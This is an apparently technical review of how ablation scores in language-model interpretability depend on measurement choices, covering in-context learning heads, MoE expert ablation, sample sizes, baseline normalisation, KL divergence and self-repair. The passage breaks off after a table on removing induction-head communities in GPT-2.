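Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Earlier work credited this ability, called in-context learning, mainly to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that which heads matter depends on how one measures in-context learning.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They did this for every head in 12 models with 70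 million to 7 billion parameters.

Next they ablated the top 1 to 20% of each kind of head, using mean values, and measured in-context learning in two ways. Few-shot accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right after seeing ten worked examples. The token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, so it measures how much the model gains from more earlier text.

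Few-shot accuracy fell much further without the function-vector heads than without the induction heads, especially in larger models. Some heads score fairly high as both types, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of the other type. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The token-loss difference instead depended more on induction heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither type mattered more than random heads.

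Some arithmetic helps to explain the reversal. Let s(t) be the ablation score at position t. Ablation adds s(50) to the loss at the 50th token and s(500) to the loss at the 500th, so

change in token-loss difference = s(50) − s(500)

This measure moves only if removing a head changes the loss by different amounts at early and late positions. If the removal adds half a nat at every position, the measure stays the same, however important the head is.

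Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations in models of about 3 billion parameters. When they removed 9% of the heads, the damage at later positions kept growing for induction heads but soon levelled off for function-vector heads. In their standard model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more at all but the first few positions, but removing induction heads had a larger effect on the token-loss difference. The ordinary ablation score and the token-loss difference therefore rank the two kinds of head in opposite orders, in the same model and on the same kind of text.

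Kapl and colleagues also tested a model they had grown by copying layers during training and one that runs some of its layers twice. In both, induction heads eventually overtook function-vector heads at late positions. In models like these, function-vector heads can therefore get the higher average score when the evaluation texts are short, and induction heads when they are long.

The way a benchmark is scored can also change how important a layer appears. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU with individual layers removed. Removing middle and deep layers caused large drops in score only when the models had to write out an answer. The models looked much more robust when the answer options were ranked by probability.

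### What the mean and the median hide

Averaging over tokens can hide as much as the choice of text can. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through eight of the 64 experts in each layer. At 500 positions in Wikipedia text, they removed up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer, starting with those the model weighted most heavily.

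In the last layer, removing seven experts raised the mean loss by 0.431 nats, but the median rise was below 0.02 nats. For at least half of the tokens, the right answer therefore lost no more than about 2% of its probability, whereas a rise equal to the mean would have removed about a third. The 95th percentile was 2.633 nats, so for the worst 5% of tokens the right answer became at least 14 times less likely. These tokens account for at least 0.13 of the 0.431 nats.

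The median alone would be just as misleading. It was below 0.02 nats in all six layers that Engmann and colleagues tested, so it does not show that the last layer is different. The mean does, since it was at most 0.083 nats in the other five layers and higher in the last. The mean is the right summary of the total increase in loss because training lowered the mean loss, and reporting a median or a high percentile next to it shows whether the increase is spread evenly across tokens. A single token would be a very poor sample here, because the seven experts would appear to do almost nothing on most tokens and to be indispensable on about one in twenty.

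Pruning often affects some tokens much more than others. *ReCal* (2026) reports that the worst-hit 20% of tokens accounted for about 82% of the damage, measured as the change in the model's predictions.

The low scores in OLMoE's earlier layers need some caution, because Engmann and colleagues ablated at one position at a time and scored the prediction at that position. In the last layer this captures the whole effect, since no later layer passes the information on to other positions. In an earlier layer, an expert's output can also affect later tokens, so removing the experts at every position could harm predictions more than these scores suggest.

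### How many tokens a score needs

A score computed on a sample of text is only an estimate of the score on all text of that kind. Let d be the rise in loss on one token. If the tokens are independent and d has standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average over n tokens is

SE = σ / √n

With σ = 0.5 nats, a standard error of 0.0025 nats requires (0.5/0.0025)² = 40,000 tokens. The 95% confidence interval is then the score plus or minus about 0.005 nats, which is enough to distinguish a score of 0.01 from zero. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tokens.

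A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic. The values in OLMoE's last layer have a mean of 0.431 and a 95th percentile of 2.633, so their standard deviation must be at least that large. With 500 positions, the standard error of the mean is at least 0.02 nats, which is small compared with a score of 0.431 but would be larger than many single-head scores.

These calculations assume that the researcher runs both versions of the model on the same tokens and subtracts the losses token by token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired differences for comparing any two models. Some tokens are hard to predict with or without the component, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty. For paired losses,

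Var(d) = Var(ablated loss) + Var(intact loss) − 2 Cov(ablated loss, intact loss)

Suppose each loss has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats and the two losses have a correlation of 0.98. The variance of d is 6.25 + 6.25 − 12.25 = 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5, as used above. If the researcher ran the two versions on different samples, the covariance would be zero and the variance of d would be 12.5. Each version would then need 2 million tokens to reach the same standard error.

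Tokens from the same document are not independent. They share a topic and a style, so a component that matters for one of them is more likely to matter for the others. Miller's formula for clustered data adds the covariance between every pair of observations in the same group. If every document supplies m tokens and d has a correlation of r between any two of them, the formula simplifies to

clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)r)

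Even a tiny correlation matters when documents are long. With r = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens from each document, the standard error is 3.3 times larger, so 40,000 tokens give an error of 0.0083 instead of 0.0025. Reaching 0.0025 would take about 440,000 tokens from 440 documents, or about 80,000 tokens from 800 documents if each supplied only 100. Short extracts from many documents therefore need fewer tokens in total, although they can't show effects that grow over a long text, such as those of induction heads. Miller found that clustering made the standard error about three times larger on a reading test with several questions per passage.

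A researcher can also estimate the error by bootstrapping: drawing many random samples from the data, with replacement, and recording how much the result varies. The samples should consist of whole documents or passages. *Squeezing the Cache, Preserving the Truth* (2026) warns that resampling individual tokens understates the error, because tokens in one passage share context. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) uses the same resampled documents for both models to keep the comparison paired.

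### Can routing statistics predict ablation scores?

Developers often decide which experts to prune based on statistics such as how often the model uses an expert, which take much less computation to collect than ablation scores. In their audit, Engmann and colleagues used paired differences to test whether an expert that ranks higher on such a statistic also has a higher ablation score at a given token.

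They tested four statistics: how often the model uses an expert, how large the expert's outputs are, how much those outputs vary, and how much weight the expert gets when active. At each of 200 token positions, they ablated the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic and, separately, the one that ranked lowest. If the statistic is a good guide to importance, removing the top-ranked expert should raise the loss more than removing the bottom-ranked one. They repeated this for five layers in each of three models, giving 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model.

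With 60 tests, some will look significant by chance. Engmann and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold from p < 0.05 to p < 0.0025 to allow for the 20 tests in each model, and required support from a second, rank-based test. None of the 60 combinations passed. The largest average difference was less than 0.23 standard deviations.

This is decent evidence that the statistics are poor guides to which expert matters at a particular token, but they may still carry some information. With 200 positions, the confidence intervals extend about 0.14 standard deviations either way, so the audit could easily miss a weak effect. Experts with larger outputs did have higher average ablation scores in 14 of 15 combinations, which would be surprising if there were no relationship. The average effect across all 15 was 0.065 standard deviations, which would take roughly 1,900 positions to detect reliably.

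As a check on the method, Engmann and colleagues also ranked experts by the weight the model gave them at the token under test. In OLMoE's last layer, this weight predicted the ablation score, with a difference of 0.231 standard deviations. They take this as proof that 200 positions are enough to find a real effect. But the best of the 60 combinations had a difference of 0.222 and also passed the stricter threshold on the main test. Engmann and colleagues rejected it because its rank test gave p = 0.036, yet they accepted the check with a rank-test value of 0.019, which also misses its own corrected threshold of 0.01. Applied consistently, the rule would accept both results or reject both, so the contrast between the useless statistics and the useful one is weaker than the audit suggests.

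The audit also doesn't show that pruning by these statistics fails in practice. Developers remove an expert for all tokens at once and often retrain the model afterwards, and the audit tested neither step.

### Choosing components on one set of prompts and scoring them on another

Researchers often score every head and report the highest scores. This overstates those scores, because the heads at the top of the list include those with errors that happened to raise their scores. If all 144 heads of GPT-2-small had a true score of zero and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest measured score would still average about 2.6 standard errors above zero.

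The remedy is to choose the components on one set of prompts and score them on another. Huang split 200 copying prompts in half, picked the top five heads on one half and measured them on the other. Their average score on the second half was 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random groups of five. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974). Selection had therefore not produced the high scores. But both halves used the same template and the same pool of common words, so the result doesn't show that the ranking would hold on natural text.

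A stricter test uses a different kind of prompt from the one used to choose the components. Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others, although four of those were variations on tasks from the original collection. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) changed the prompts more. They chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using artificial prompts in which only the number and order of two repeated letters varied, then tested them on English prompts that contained 16 reports, such as "the item is open", and asked which state had more support. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while removing eight random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. Overfitting to the artificial prompts is very unlikely to explain this result.

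Repeated runs can't replace tests on new prompts. In three of the four letter orderings that Li and colleagues used, the number of each letter determines the whole prompt, so every run with the same counts uses identical text. The same heads ranked highest each time, but Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't show how stable the choice of heads would be on other prompts.

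## How the baseline loss affects the score

A score of 0.1 nats can come from a model that predicts well or from one that has barely begun to learn, so its meaning depends on the baseline loss. The baseline also affects how large the score appears, because a small rise in nats can be a large rise in perplexity when the baseline loss is high.

### Nats and perplexity

Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If L is the baseline loss and s is the ablation score, ablation moves the perplexity from e^L to e^(L + s), so

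rise in perplexity = baseline perplexity × (e^s − 1)

When s is 0.1, the part in brackets is 0.105. Perplexity then rises by about 2.1 (from 20.1 to 22.2) if the baseline loss is 3.0 nats, and by about 42 (from 403 to 446) if it is 6.0 nats. A loss of 3.0 is close to the 3.12 that *YuriiFormer* (2026) reports for the smallest GPT-2 model on a large collection of web pages. A loss of 6.0 is more like that of an early checkpoint.

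The twentyfold gap comes entirely from the baseline. In both cases perplexity rose by 10.5%, and the typical probability of the right token fell by 9.5%. Comparing absolute perplexity rises between a good and a poor model therefore tends to make components look more important in the poor one, whatever the components do. The loss increase in nats is the natural log of the ratio of ablated to baseline perplexity. A rise from 20 to 30 is 0.405 nats, while a rise from 400 to 410 is 0.025.

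The same improvement in loss takes more training in a better model, so measuring the score in nats doesn't fully correct for the baseline loss. In the 134-million-parameter model of Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, lowering the loss by about 0.08 nats took one doubling of the data at first and two doublings later.

### Headroom

A model that has learned little has little performance to lose when a component is ablated. Its headroom is the difference between its baseline loss and the loss of a reference that uses no information about the text. The simplest reference gives every token the same probability, so its loss is ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives a reference loss of about 10.8 nats. With that vocabulary, a model with a baseline loss of 3.1 nats has 7.7 nats of headroom, and one with a loss of 10.6 has 0.2.

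Token frequencies alone give a lower reference. If the r-th most common token in GPT-2's vocabulary has a frequency proportional to 1/r (Zipf's law), a model that always predicts those frequencies has a loss of about 7.6 nats. Context lowers the reference further. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calls the lowest loss that any model could reach from the previous n tokens H_n, which falls as n grows.

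Language models appear to pass these reference losses in order. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared models' predictions with fixed distributions throughout training. The predictions first approached plain word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, and only later became more nuanced. A model with a loss of 7.6 nats may have learned the word frequencies and little else. Its loss is 3.2 nats lower than uniform guessing would give, yet its attention heads could all score near zero, as they often do on a training plateau. A transformer without attention can still predict from the current token, so the word-pair loss is probably the best reference for attention heads.

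Headroom doesn't set an upper limit on the score, because an ablated model can be confidently wrong. If it gives a wrong token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over GPT-2's other tokens, its loss is 15.4 nats, well above the 10.8 for uniform guessing. Even a model with random weights can do worse than guessing. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its training loss started at 8.93 nats, while uniform guessing would give 8.32. Random weights produce uneven predictions, and if the logits vary at random with variance σ², the extra loss is about σ²/2. A score larger than the headroom is a strong sign of spoofing, because a model that only lost information, and adjusted its predictions to match, would do no worse than guessing.

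Accuracy, unlike loss, has a worst possible value. GPT-2-small got 0.0% of the arithmetic answers right in Huang's tests, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, although the log-probability of the right answer averaged −7.44 nats and could still fall. When accuracy is near 100%, as on the copying task (99.5%), an ablation can reduce the model's confidence in the right answer without lowering accuracy.

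Some researchers avoid both limits by measuring the correct token's logit. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports an ablation of Pythia-1B in which, relative to controls, the loss rose by 1.95 standard deviations while the logit fell by 52.5. It recommends the logit as the main measure and the loss as a conservative one. But lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a large drop in one logit doesn't necessarily make the predictions worse.

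### Raw difference, ratio and share of headroom

Researchers can report a score as it stands, divide it by the baseline loss, or divide it by the headroom. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses headroom:

relative drop = (clean − ablated)/(clean − chance)

Here "clean" is the intact model's result. Jiang applies the formula to accuracy, but it also works for loss because both differences change sign.

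Within one model and one text, every component has the same baseline and the same headroom, so all three measures rank components identically. They can disagree when a comparison covers different models, checkpoints or texts. Here are three invented heads from models with GPT-2's vocabulary, with uniform guessing as chance:

| Head and setting | Baseline loss | Ablated loss | Raw difference | Ratio to baseline | Share of headroom |
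|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained model on easy code | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 60% | 3% |
| B, trained model on web text | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 30% | 12% |
| C, early checkpoint on web text | 9.8 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 6% | 60% |

Head B has the largest raw difference, head A the largest ratio, and head C the largest share of headroom. The raw difference measures how much ablation raises the loss per token, and the share of headroom measures the fraction of the model's learned improvement that ablation removes. All three rankings are valid, but the ratio is harder to justify because part of any baseline loss comes from unpredictability in the text itself, which no model could remove. A head tested on less predictable text therefore gets a lower ratio even if ablating it raises the loss by the same amount.

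The ratio is least useful when the baseline is close to zero. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) gives an example from OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model. For each of 16 Python constructs, Wilam zeroed the 5% of MLP neurons that responded to it most strongly, and measured the loss where the grammar fixes the next token. For "try" statements, this raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than zeroing a random set of the same size, from a baseline of 0.088. For "lambda" expressions, it raised the loss by 4.99 nats more, from a baseline of 1.40. The two raw differences are within 20% of each other, but the ratios are 68 and 3.6. Perplexity reverses the order, rising by about 420 for "try" and 590 for "lambda" if zeroing the random sets did not raise the loss.

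The share of headroom is unreliable when the baseline is close to chance. With a baseline of 10.75 nats and chance at 10.8, a score of 0.02 nats becomes a share of 40%. If the score has a standard error of 0.02 nats, the share's standard error is 40 percentage points. The share also depends heavily on the reference. Head C's baseline of 9.8 nats is already worse than the 7.6 nats for word frequencies, so with that reference its share is −27%, as if removing the head had helped. The raw difference is still defined in such a model, but a low value could mean either that the head is useless or that the model has almost no performance to lose.

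The average score divided by the average headroom can differ a lot from the average of each prompt's own share, because the latter gives great weight to prompts with almost no headroom. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) warns of this in tests of how models recover information after unlearning it. It also reports that the choice of measure changed the sign of a comparison for Qwen3.5-9B, which was negative in every configuration when based on the gain over the starting value but positive when based on the share of headroom.

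Comparing models with different tokenizers takes further care, because uniform guessing gives a loss of 8.3 nats per token with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 10.8 with 50,257. Subtracting each tokenizer's own word-frequency loss doesn't remove the difference. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) explains that this is a legitimate measure of improvement over a reference, but that the reference and the number of bytes per token both change with the tokenizer. The reference doesn't affect a raw ablation score, because subtracting it from the losses before and after ablation leaves their difference unchanged. Dividing the total rise in loss by bytes of text instead of tokens then gives both models' scores in the same unit.

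### What "Refit the Probe" found

Jiang had good reason to correct for chance, because some tasks were much easier to guess than others. In the parity task, the model outputs whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far, and chance is 50%. In another task, it outputs the current nesting depth of a string of brackets, and Jiang puts chance at 9.1%, or one in 11. A fall from perfect accuracy to 50% removes all of the model's accuracy above chance on parity, but only 55% of it on brackets.

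The 9.1% baseline treats all 11 depths as equally likely. If some depths are more common, a model that always answers with the most common one scores higher, just as predicting from word frequencies beats uniform guessing. Skewed labels clearly mattered in Jiang's test on real code, where only 7 of 16 possible values occurred, and ordinary accuracy differed from accuracy averaged over the classes by as much as 0.55.

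Jiang's main experiments tested whether models use information that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can read. Researchers often test this by deleting the direction the probe uses and measuring how much the model's accuracy drops. Jiang did this in five small architectures, including transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design. On parity and a task about composing permutations, the relative drop was never above 4.9%. But a newly trained probe could still read the information after the deletion, so the small drop doesn't show that the models didn't need it. In one Mamba model, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 with the new probe.

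Jiang then trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained another, and repeated this until the probes performed at chance or 100 directions were gone. The relative drop was now between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. On tasks other than brackets, deleting the same number of random directions produced a relative drop of at most 0.039. The earlier low scores had come from an ablation that left the information in place. On brackets, deleting 100 random directions produced a relative drop of 0.586 in the transformer, so deleting 32 is a fairer comparison. With 32, the relative drop was 0.829 for probe directions and 0.038 for random ones.

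Correcting for chance doesn't make results from easy and hard tasks fully comparable. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) uses retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after a removal (one minus the relative drop). The researchers removed blocks from networks that label each item in a sequence. Retention after ablation fell steeply as the task got harder, but it stayed fairly flat when they retrained the networks without the blocks.

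Rescaling can fail even within one model when we compare two abilities. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) looked for components that mattered more for producing words than for understanding them. In GPT-2, the largest damage to production was over 100 times the median. Three ways of standardising the damage each gave an index that mostly tracked the total damage, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.97. Ranking the components separately on each ability almost completely removed this correlation, but ranks have a limited range, and the test could no longer single out any one component.

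### The true tokens or the intact model's output

Some researchers, such as Li and Janson, compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's instead of with the true next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

where p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, q(t) is the ablated model's probability, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This needs no right answer, so it suits open-ended prompts. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), the intact model writes an answer, both versions process that same text, and the researchers average the divergence over its tokens.

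The ordinary ablation score and the KL divergence both average ln(p(t)/q(t)), but the ablation score uses the tokens that actually come next, while the KL divergence uses tokens drawn from the intact model's predictions. The two measures agree if those predictions match the true frequencies. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) offers some evidence that trained models come close to this. At the end of pretraining, the mean loss of OLMo 2 and Pythia models equalled their mean entropy, which is the loss they would have if the text had come from their own predictions. Because this match is only on average, it doesn't guarantee that the two measures agree for every component. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) tested methods for choosing which layers to swap between a small and a large model, and found that KL divergence and perplexity worked similarly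 well, though KL was more consistent.

In a poorly trained model, ablating a head can lower the loss. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8, and ablating a head changes both to 0.5. The loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69 nats, so the ablation score is −0.92 nats. The KL divergence is 0.19 nats, but because it is never negative, it doesn't show whether the head was helping or hurting the prediction.

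### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured both kinds of effect for single weights. They rewrote their 2.9-million-parameter transformer as about 331 million "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct effect of one unit, such as a token or a feature, on another unit or on a logit. A weight's effectiveness is how far it moves the output, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

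Here a lists what the weight adds to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of those numbers when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. The formula is a second-order estimate of the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) points out that a first-order estimate is always zero, because KL divergence has a slope of zero at the intact model's output.

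A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researcher removes it, which makes it an ablation score for a single weight. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token whose probability is 0.1. Its effectiveness is ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045. Removing it raises the loss by 0.935 nats when that token comes next and lowers it by 0.065 when another token does. If the token comes next a fraction f of the time, then

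helpfulness = f − 0.065

If the model's prediction is correct and f is 0.1, helpfulness is 0.035, which is also the exact KL divergence. If the token never comes next, helpfulness is −0.065. Effectiveness is 0.045 in both cases.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, which they round to 0.1. The model's loss on test text was 3.38 nats, which is 4.94 below the loss from uniform guessing, so these increases are only 0.2% and 1.4% of that gap. Pruning by the size of the virtual weights did much worse.

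Effectiveness is therefore a good way to find weights the model can do without, but it can't replace helpfulness. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no effect on the loss, and those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective were helpful, and within each type of weight they were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Some harmful weights were still quite effective. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the most harmful weights were mixed in with helpful ones across the upper part of the effectiveness range.

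### Negative scores

A harmful weight has a negative ablation score. Training leaves some harmful virtual weights in place because it can't remove one without changing many others. Virtual weights are products of the model's real weights, and all of them pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. Turner and colleagues give the example of the token "IN", as in the all-capitals word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose largest virtual weight to any logit favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, the harmful effects added up to about a thirteenth of the helpful ones.

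Whole attention heads can also score below zero. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed heads one at a time from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that doing so could raise its average recall by up to 1.2%. The best of 144 results is bound to include some luck, but removing all the apparently harmful heads together brought further gains on several test sets. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) looks for such heads by fitting a gate to every head twice, once with pressure to keep the gates open and once with pressure to close them. It labels a head "interfering" if its gate closes even under pressure to stay open.

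A negative score can also be due to noise. Among Huang's random groups of five heads, one in twenty scored −0.033 nats or lower on copying. Even a clearly negative score applies only to the text tested. In Hinostroza and colleagues' experiments, the Mistral layer whose removal improved mathematics was useful for programming. On text like the training data, strongly harmful heads should be rare in a well-trained model because training can shrink a head's output weights, but training has had less time to do this in an early checkpoint.

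Sometimes an ablation lowers the loss only by making the model less confident, not by making it better at choosing the right token. Suppose a model gives its top guess a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01, but is right 80% of the time. Its loss is 0.93 nats. If an ablation lowers its confidence to 0.80 without changing any of its guesses, its accuracy stays the same, but the loss falls to 0.50 and the score is −0.43. A researcher can check for this by comparing the intact model's mean entropy with its mean loss on the same text. If the model is overconfident, its mean entropy will be lower than its mean loss.

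## When other components cover for the missing one

A component that contributes to the model's output can still score zero if another component can make the same contribution. Suppose heads A and B carry the same signal and the model needs only one of them. Removing either one alone leaves the loss unchanged, so each scores zero, but removing both raises the loss by 1 nat.

One head can cover for another without changing its output, because the loss flattens out once the model is confident. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and each of two heads adds 10 to the right token's lead in logits. Removing one head halves the lead but raises the loss only from practically zero to 0.00005 nats, while removing both raises it to 0.693 nats. In other cases, which researchers call self-repair, the remaining components change their outputs after an ablation and partly compensate for the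 missing one.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the joint score among the components. It imagines removing all the components one at a time and averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of i = average of [L(S and i removed) − L(S removed)]

Here L is the loss and S is the set of components removed before i. Removing A first adds 0 to the loss, and then removing B adds 1. In the opposite order, B adds 0 and A adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each head 0.5, and these values sum to the joint score of 1.

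An exact calculation requires the loss for every possible subset of components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2-small, that means 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, runs over the text. Sampling random orders is feasible, but a thousand orders still take 144,000 runs, compared with 144 for scoring each head alone. A sample of that size would give the toy heads' values a standard error of 0.016.

Shapley values also don't distinguish redundant heads from independent ones, even though redundancy is the reason for using them. Two independent heads that each reduce the loss by 0.5 nats get the same values as the redundant heads A and B. In a random removal order, half of the other heads are also already missing, on average, when a given head is removed, so much of its value measures its effect in a badly damaged model.

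Comparing the joint score with the sum of the single scores is more informative. The difference is 1 for the redundant pair and 0 for the independent one. But if any one of three heads suffices, each head and each pair scores 0, and only removing all three shows that they matter. GPT-2-small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so researchers need some way to choose which groups to test.

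### Direct and total effects

McGrath and colleagues use definitions from causal inference to distinguish an ablation's total effect from its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the model's output when all later components respond to the ablation. An ablation score is this effect measured on the loss. The direct effect is the change in output when every other component keeps the value it had in the intact run.

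A component's direct effect on the logits is easy to compute because its output is one term in the sum that forms the final residual stream. Multiplying that term by the model's output matrix, with the final normalisation held fixed, gives the direct effect. An early head can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect, because it affects the logits mainly through later layers that use its output.

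Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### The origin of the idea

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced GPT-2-small's circuit for IOI, the name-completion task, and found "backup" heads that took over when the main ones were removed. The paper suggested that dropout might have trained the model to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

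They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport that Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last position with that layer's output on each of 15 other prompts. They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, since an ablation might also break later layers. In most layers, however, the total effect was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

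Late MLP blocks also compensated, by lowering the top token's logit less after an ablation than they did in the intact model. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where almost all of it came from the MLP blocks and there was little sign of another attention layer compensating.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to general text. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and also tested other Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied too much to describe with a single percentage. For the same head, self-repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another.

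Part of the repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and what remains is scaled up. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor scales the rest up by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

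That kind of repair restores much less of the loss than of the logit, because rescaling raises the wrong tokens' logits too. If the nearest rival has a logit of 13, it rises to 13.26. The right token's lead falls from 2 to 1.53, and without rescaling it would have fallen to 1.5. Rescaling therefore restores 58% of the lost logit but only 6% of the lost lead, so percentages of self-repair measured in logits don't carry over to ablation scores in nats.

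Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLP response to small sets of neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

### What later work confirmed and changed

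*Conditional Co-Ablation* confirms that the IOI backups compensate for removed heads. Three "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Removing them lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers fixed the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was helping to maintain it. Removing the name-movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the normalisation was fixed, so rescaling doesn't explain most of that growth.

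Ahmad and colleagues dispute that ablation switches anything on. In their true-or-false tests, they gradually weakened the signal from one or two key neurons in each model and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the signal. Of these 68 components, 52 contributed more as the signal weakened, and the researchers call them counterweights. On this account, a counterweight always opposes the signal, and ablation merely ends that opposition. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test were also counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response on the true-or-false task.

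The straight line is good evidence against a backup that stays off until the signal drops below some threshold. It doesn't rule out a backup that compensates in proportion to what is missing, because that would produce the same line. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by the slope of the line, so a component can qualify even if it was helping before the ablation. The IOI backups together added 0.57 to the right name's lead before the ablation, so "opposition" describes them poorly.

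Some compensation may come from corrections that models make even when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they removed a layer's output, the next layer instead pushed in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. The pattern is learned, since OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of its training but had begun to show it by 21%. GPT-2 doesn't show it, yet has the IOI backups, so this correction can't be the only source of self-repair.

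### Removing whole communities of heads

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) tested how much a model's ability to copy depends on its most obvious induction heads. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the original tokens minus the average loss on the copy. In GPT-2-small it was 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40 nats.

Wang picked the five heads in each model whose attention patterns most clearly showed induction. To find a larger group, Wang used the weights to measure how closely each head's output directions matched the directions that later heads read from. A clustering algorithm then grouped closely matched heads into communities, and Wang ablated the community where the induction heads were concentrated. Wang used mean ablation throughout.

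The table shows the percentage of the induction gain that each ablation removed. Each control is the median over five random sets of heads, all the same size as the community. The layer-matched sets also have the same number of heads in each layer as the community, while the size-matched sets contain only heads from outside it.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
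|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
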